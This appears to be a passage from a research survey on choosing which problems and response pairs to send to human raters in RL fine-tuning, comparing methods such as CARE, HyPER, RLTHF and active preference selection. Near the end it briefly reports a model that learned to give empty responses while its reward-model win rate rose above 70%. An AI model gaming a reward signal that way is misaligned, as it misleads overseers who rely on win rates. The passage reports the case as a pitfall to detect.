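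CARE would also be slower with real people than in these experiments, where the answers were already stored. Two passes through the problems take about 544 steps, and each step needs about 13 new answers before training can continue. If 13 people worked in parallel and each answer took 20 minutes, training would spend about 180 hours waiting, compared with 22 hours for the whole training run on the 4-billion-parameter model. Requesting answers for many steps at once would reduce the delay, but the predicted gaps would be older when the answers arrived. The 20% budget also applies to each batch, so if CARE chose different problems on the second pass, people would answer up to 40% of the dataset.

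### Do wrong labels cancel out?

The corrective advantage gap treats each problem separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this is a mistake, because a model updates on a whole batch at once. They estimate that a problem's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label matters only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels.

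In all five models tested, the update computed from majority answers pointed in the same direction as the update computed from true answers on the same rollouts, after correcting for sampling noise. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but training on the majority answers was still expected to make correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

Scoring errors that follow a rule change the direction of the training update more than random errors do. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the scores at random, the direction didn't change. When they flipped the same share according to response length, the cosine between the resulting update and the true one fell to 0.29. The cosine turned negative when they flipped about 30% this way.

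This seriously challenges ranking problems by their individual gaps, but it doesn't make human answers unnecessary. Wilson and colleagues trained one model for 20 steps with majority answers as labels and, separately, with true answers. Its majority-vote accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority answers and to 84.5% with true answers. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would, and the team didn't analyse longer runs, where collapse usually happens.

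The two sets of results may be compatible. Wilson and colleagues used batches of 256 problems and estimate that the shared, correct direction starts to dominate at a batch size of around 40 or 50. Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 and updated the model on 32 problems at a time, so wrong labels had less chance to cancel out. Errors can also become more alike as training continues. If a model learns to write "0" for every problem, the wrong labels all push it in the same direction, so a larger batch won't cancel them out.

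If the cancellation holds for most errors, the best answers to buy are those that correct repeated mistakes. For example, a model that always confuses percentages with percentage points will make the same error on hundreds of problems, though the gap on each one may be moderate. A developer could look for such mistakes in a random sample of checked answers, then buy more answers to problems of that kind. None of these experiments tested that approach.

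### Whether easy problems are enough

One reason to label easy problems is that people can answer them quickly and accurately. Answers to the hardest problems cost more and may be wrong if the problems are beyond the raters' ability. Labelling only easy problems would work well if the model could apply what it learned from them to hard ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this on six datasets in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They fitted the Rasch model to results from more than 4,000 language models on each dataset and sorted the questions into ten equal bins by difficulty. They then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

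Training helped most on difficulty bins close to the one the model had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but their performance dropped quickly from the middle of the range upward. On some datasets, they did worse on distant bins than before training. Training on hard questions didn't reliably improve performance on easy ones, and on a set of varied reasoning tasks it reduced it.

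GSM8K was a partial exception, because Qwen models trained on one bin improved moderately on others, though Llama models mostly didn't. The hardest-tenth study relied mainly on GSM8K and used two Qwen models, so its success with hard problems may be partly due to an unusually favourable setting.

The cross-difficulty results don't transfer directly to GRPO, because Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. This can itself lower scores, as it did for every model on competition mathematics until the team replaced the supplied solutions with correct ones written by models. GRPO trains on the model's own responses, so it may avoid some of this damage. Most of the bins were also small, with about 130 questions each on GSM8K. Still, the GRPO results agree on easy problems, since training on the easiest tenth of GSM8K gave Qwen and Phi-4 models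 by far the smallest gains.

"Easy" in this study means easy for language models. Questions that are easy for people are scattered across the bins. On MMLU-Pro, the usual human measures of difficulty were mostly uncorrelated or negatively correlated with difficulty for models. One question for third-graders, which asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, fell in the hardest bin of its dataset. Two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A faulty answer key could also explain a result like this, so the key needs a quick check first. If the key is right, such questions are among the best to have people answer, because a person can do so in seconds and the model's majority answer is likely to be wrong.

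## Choosing which response comparisons go to people

In RLHF, people usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so a developer with more comparisons than people can judge has to choose which pairs of responses to send them, as well as which prompts.

### Margin and uncertainty

How easy it is to compare two responses can depend on the responses, even when the prompt is the same. If a prompt asks for a summary of a lease, a careful reader can easily choose between a good summary and one with the wrong rent. But there may be no settled answer when both summaries are accurate and differ only in tone.

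People's choices are less stable when the responses seem close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use stored information about them, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The difference has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the evidence is weak.

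A reward model predicts how close a pair is through its margin, the score of response A minus the score of response B. A margin near zero can mean that the responses are about equally good. It can also mean that the reward model has seen too few similar pairs to tell them apart. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs an estimate of the margin's uncertainty, for instance from how much several reward models differ. Here are three invented pairs:

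| Pair | Predicted margin | Uncertainty (half-width of the interval) | Half-width minus size of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accurate lease summaries | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two answers about an unfamiliar law | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A good summary and a poor one | 4 | 2 | −2 |

The lease summaries are close in quality, so another label will improve the reward model little. The answers about the law might differ greatly, so a label could improve it a lot. In the last pair, the winner is clear, though the size of the gap is uncertain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proposes choosing the pair with the highest value in the last column. A negative value means the whole interval lies on one side of zero, so the reward model can already predict the winner.

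Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, select pairs by uncertainty alone. Their reward model measures how far a pair lies from its training data, and distant pairs go to a stronger AI judge. This improved accuracy more than sending the judge the same number of random pairs. They ignore how close the two responses are because they expect a better judge to add little when the preference is nearly even. The same argument applies to human raters, though the study didn't send any pairs to people.

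### HyPER: learning which mixture works

HyPER, a method from Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, doesn't try to find individual mistakes. It learns which mixtures of human and AI labels produce good reward models:

1. Both people and GPT-4 label every pair in the MultiPref dataset.
2. The researchers create many versions of the dataset, with human labels on different pairs and GPT-4 labels on the rest.
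3. They train a reward model on each version and score it on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.
4. They fit a quadratic regression that predicts this score from the number of human-labelled pairs of each type, such as pairs with long prompts or similar responses.
5. They simulate many ways to divide a dataset between people and the AI, predict a score for each, and choose the division with the highest prediction.

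The quadratic form allows human labels to have diminishing or even negative returns. Suppose, for example, that n human labels on one type of pair add 0.01n − 0.000005n² points. The first 1,000 labels add 5 points, and the next 1,000 cancel that gain. If there were 2,000 such pairs, the best division would send only 1,000 to people.

Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels, and 2–3% better on other benchmarks, where they had to pick the best of several responses. In *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the method, Miranda (2024) reports that human labels on about 37% of MultiPref were enough to beat human labels on all of it. The team recruited the people who provided these labels through the crowdwork platform Prolific.

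People helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had a moderate number of goals and constraints. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI. If so, sending the most complex prompts to people would not be the best use of their time.

HyPER's larger gains are on RewardBench, the benchmark it uses to choose its mixture, so the 2–3% is a safer guide to what a developer would gain elsewhere. If RewardBench's correct answers resemble GPT-4's choices more than users' choices do, the regression will recommend too few human labels. Setting up the method is expensive because it requires both human and GPT-4 labels on thousands of pairs, and training many reward models. But the routing also worked on other preference datasets, so a developer might not have to repeat all of this work.

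### RLTHF: looking for wrong AI labels

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for individual AI labels that are likely to be wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The reward model then scores the same pairs. The margin is the score of the response GPT-4o preferred minus the score of the other response, so it is negative when the reward model ranks the pair the opposite way. This can happen even for pairs the reward model was trained on, because it learns the patterns that most labels follow, and some labels don't fit them.

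The method sorts the pairs by margin and looks for two bends in the resulting curve. The upper bend marks the end of the region where the reward model strongly agrees with the labels, and the lower bend marks the start of the region where many labels are probably wrong. If the upper bend is at a margin of 2, the pairs are treated as follows:

| Margin in favour of GPT-4o's label | Action |
|---|---|
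| Above 2 | Keep the label |
| Between the two bends | Keep the labels nearer the upper bend and leave out the rest for now |
| From the lower bend down to −2 | Send pairs to people, starting at −2, until the round's budget runs out |
| Below −2 | Reverse the label without asking anyone |

The cutoff for reversing labels is the negative of the upper bend's value. A strongly negative margin means the pair has clear features of the kind the reward model has learned to recognise, but GPT-4o chose the response that the reward model scored lower.

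The next reward model trains on the retained labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated four times so that the AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. The process then starts again. In each round, people label 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole. The final reward model labels every pair.

Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 161,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, and on TL;DR, a set of 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used human labels for about 9,700 comparisons (6%) in HH-RLHF and about 6,500 (7%) in TL;DR.

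| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's choices | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the RLTHF reward model | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate after training on GPT-4o labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate with the same number of human labels, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate with RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate with human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates show how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's response to that of the same model before preference training.

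The "human" labels in this experiment came from existing datasets, not new raters, and Xu and colleagues had altered many of them. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as correct. They explained that the original labels contain many mistakes, which end up among the pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Training on the altered labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR.

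But the change also makes the test easier, because a reward model can predict the altered labels, whereas real raters would often contradict themselves and one another on the disputed pairs. The 6–7% figure also leaves out the full set of human labels that Xu and colleagues needed to produce the altered ones. The result shows that the method can recover a consistent set of preferences from few labels, but not that real raters could supply those labels.

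The advantage over random selection is also hard to interpret, because the random baseline may have done badly for lack of two other steps, repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful AI labels. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, the reward model reached 87.7% on HH-RLHF after five rounds. Without those two steps it reached only 75.8%, compared with 75.7% when it received no human labels, so well-chosen human labels made almost no difference when mixed into unfiltered AI labels. As with CARE's choice of reference answers, a fair test of selection would use the same two steps with randomly chosen labels.

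### Pairs with a large gap

HyPER and RLTHF start with fixed pairs. A developer can also generate many responses to each prompt and choose which two to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of choosing the pair, using responses from 30 models. For most of the methods below, a group of small networks predicted each response's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction, and an AI judge labelled the chosen pair.

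They used the labelled pairs to train a reward model and, separately, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model.

| How the two responses were chosen | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
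| One probably good, one probably bad (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two probably good responses (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Large Qwen model against a small one, no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DPO worked better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large gap than with 60,000 chosen at random. The claim that one-sixth of the data is enough is based on this result. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset. Melikidze and colleagues think clear contrasts give a less noisy training signal than comparisons of two strong answers.

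The last row shows why this result is a poor guide to buying human labels. The researchers assumed, without anyone judging the pairs, that the 32-billion-parameter model's response was better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's, and this produced the largest DPO gain in the table. A pair with an obvious winner can be excellent for training, but a person's verdict on it adds little because the winner is already clear.

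Choosing the most uncertain comparison was worse than choosing at random for DPO, but not for the reward model, where it did 1.9 points better. That gain is just under the 2 points below which Melikidze and colleagues treat differences on that test as noise. A reward model has to rank both similar and very different responses, so it may benefit from comparisons too subtle to help DPO.

### Two meanings of "margin"

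Some of the disagreement arises because "margin" refers to two quantities. An external margin is the difference in quality between two responses according to a separate reward model. An implicit margin is how much more DPO training has raised the probability of one response than of the other, relative to the starting model. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two, and recommends dropping pairs with a small margin on either measure. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead recommends keeping pairs with small implicit margins, on the grounds that the model has yet to learn them.

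*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) combines the two by favouring pairs with a large external margin and a small implicit one, where one response is clearly better but the model doesn't yet favour it. But two terrible responses can have the same margin as two good ones, as *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) points out.

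Methods that choose among pairs with existing labels save training time but no human time, though their logic can still help a developer decide which new labels to buy. The Bradley-Terry model implies that if the true margin between two responses is 0.2, a rater will pick the more popular one 55% of the time. If an AI judge is no better than a coin flip on such pairs, replacing its verdicts with a person's removes 5 errors per 100 labels. If the true margin is 2, the rater picks the more popular response 88% of the time, and replacing the verdicts of an AI judge that is still guessing removes 38 errors per 100 labels. The best pairs to have people label are therefore clear to people but unclear to the AI, and a small predicted margin alone can't identify them.

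### Uncertain pairs and the null result

Zhao and Jun tested their combined score on human labels from HH-RLHF. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a simple scoring layer on top of it, adding labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, their method predicted held-out human choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. It also chose better responses from sets of eight, according to two reward models, though some of those gains were within the margin of error. Choosing comparisons with the smallest predicted margin, without considering uncertainty, improved slowly at first on the human data and did far worse than the other methods on simulated data.

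Their method is designed to identify the winner of every pair, however narrow the preference. By their analysis, settling a pair with a true margin of 0.1 takes about 80 times as many labels as settling one with a margin of 1. Yet at a margin of 0.1, only 52.5% of raters would choose the winner, so few users would notice a mistake. A developer using real raters should cap the number of labels collected for any one pair.

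*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports a much larger gain. Its system matched ordinary RLHF on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. The system models the reward model's uncertainty and chooses comparisons that should be informative. It also changes the training signal and updates the language model and reward model as labels arrive, while the baseline learns from a fixed dataset. Choosing better comparisons may therefore account for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels.

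*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) isolates the effect of selection better. It uses online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new responses for comparison as it trains, and varies only how the pairs are chosen. Active selection produced no consistent gain over random choice. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, random choice had the higher win rate on all three models tested (86% to 79%, 85% to 66% and 69% to 65%), though active selection preserved slightly more accuracy on general benchmarks.

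However, their active method picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. By the reasoning above, the model already has a strong preference on those pairs, so the method doesn't test near-ties. Both responses in each pair also came from the model in training, so they probably differed less in quality than the responses from Melikidze and colleagues' 30 models.

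| Study | Pairs favoured | Source of labels | Main test | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun | Winner still uncertain | Existing human labels | Held-out human choices | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Large predicted gap in quality | AI judge | Standard benchmarks | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Uncertain prompt, large implicit margin | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Win rate according to the model that supplied the labels | No consistent gain |

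These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the studies select different pairs for different kinds of training. None of the studies had people label newly selected pairs, so they don't show how much selection would save with real raters.

The choice of evaluator also matters, because a developer who looks only at win rates can miss both a model's collapse and the benefit of active selection. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a model learned to give empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts, while its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%. Active selection prevented such collapses on that model, while random selection sometimes allowed them.

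Oh and colleagues also object that active selection made each training cycle 20 times slower, at 181 seconds instead of 9. This delay is serious when an AI judge supplies the labels, but it matters much less with people, who can take seven minutes to compare two long responses. For a developer paying human raters, the stronger objection is that the extra time brought no reliable improvement.

### Whose preferences the labels represent

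A rule that makes labels more consistent can also remove minority preferences. Suppose 80% of raters like detailed answers and 20% like brief ones. A reward model trained on everyone's choices will learn to favour detail, and the minority's choices will look like errors. Reversing them, as Xu and colleagues did with up to a quarter of their human labels, would make the labels more consistent but misrepresent what those raters preferred.

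Selecting pairs at random also gives more weight to people who contributed more of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected personal preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. The median participant completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249. If a developer drew comparisons at random from that dataset, the most active participant would have nearly ten times the influence of the median one.

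Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make the allocation between people explicit. An AI model predicts each person's choices, and the developer can replace 20% of those predictions with real choices. Each person has a score U, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. A bought label counts as having no error. The priority of buying a particular label is approximately

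s × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ−1),

where s is the expected squared error of the AI's prediction, w is the weight the developer gives that person, and ρ controls how much extra attention goes to people whom the labels represent poorly. With ρ = 1, the last factor disappears. With ρ = −5, a label for someone with U = 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as an equally useful label for someone with U = 0.90.

The table shows average scores, out of 100, for one collection of simulated people. The priority group is a random tenth of them.

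| Labels bought | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20%, at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20%, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20%, double weight for the priority group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Buying labels at random removes a fifth of the error simply because it replaces a fifth of the labels, while Ding and colleagues' method removes nearly half. Favouring the priority group does little harm to everyone else in this example, but that depends on the setting. When the developer doubles the group's weight and keeps ρ = 1, more than a third of the budget goes to the group, which is a tenth of the population, and scores fall both on average and for the worst-served.

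These choices affected the trained model much less than they affected the data. Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the weights and ρ on two collections, and each measure of how well the model predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points across the settings. Using their method instead of random selection improved these measures by at least 0.37 points. A fairer allocation of labels may therefore barely change the trained model, so a developer who wants to serve a neglected group has to check the model as well as the data.

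The people and preferences in the training experiments were synthetic. In a small check, 13 real raters ranked responses by how well they suited a described person. Responses from the model trained with 20% of the true labels ranked first in 27% of cases, compared with 38% for the model trained with all of them. The check did not test whether the model served the raters' own preferences.

Real raters would also expose a weakness in the priority formula. If the AI predicts a probability p that someone will prefer response A, and the best available estimate of the true probability is μ, the expected squared error is

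s = (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The last term is the randomness in the person's own choice. When p and μ are both 50%, s is 0.25, although the prediction is exactly right. When p is 60% and μ is 90%, s is 0.18. The rule would therefore request a label for the first case before the second, and it would favor people who often change their minds, whose labels reveal little about their lasting preferences. Ranking by (p − μ)² alone would direct the labeling budget to people whose choices the AI predicts poorly.
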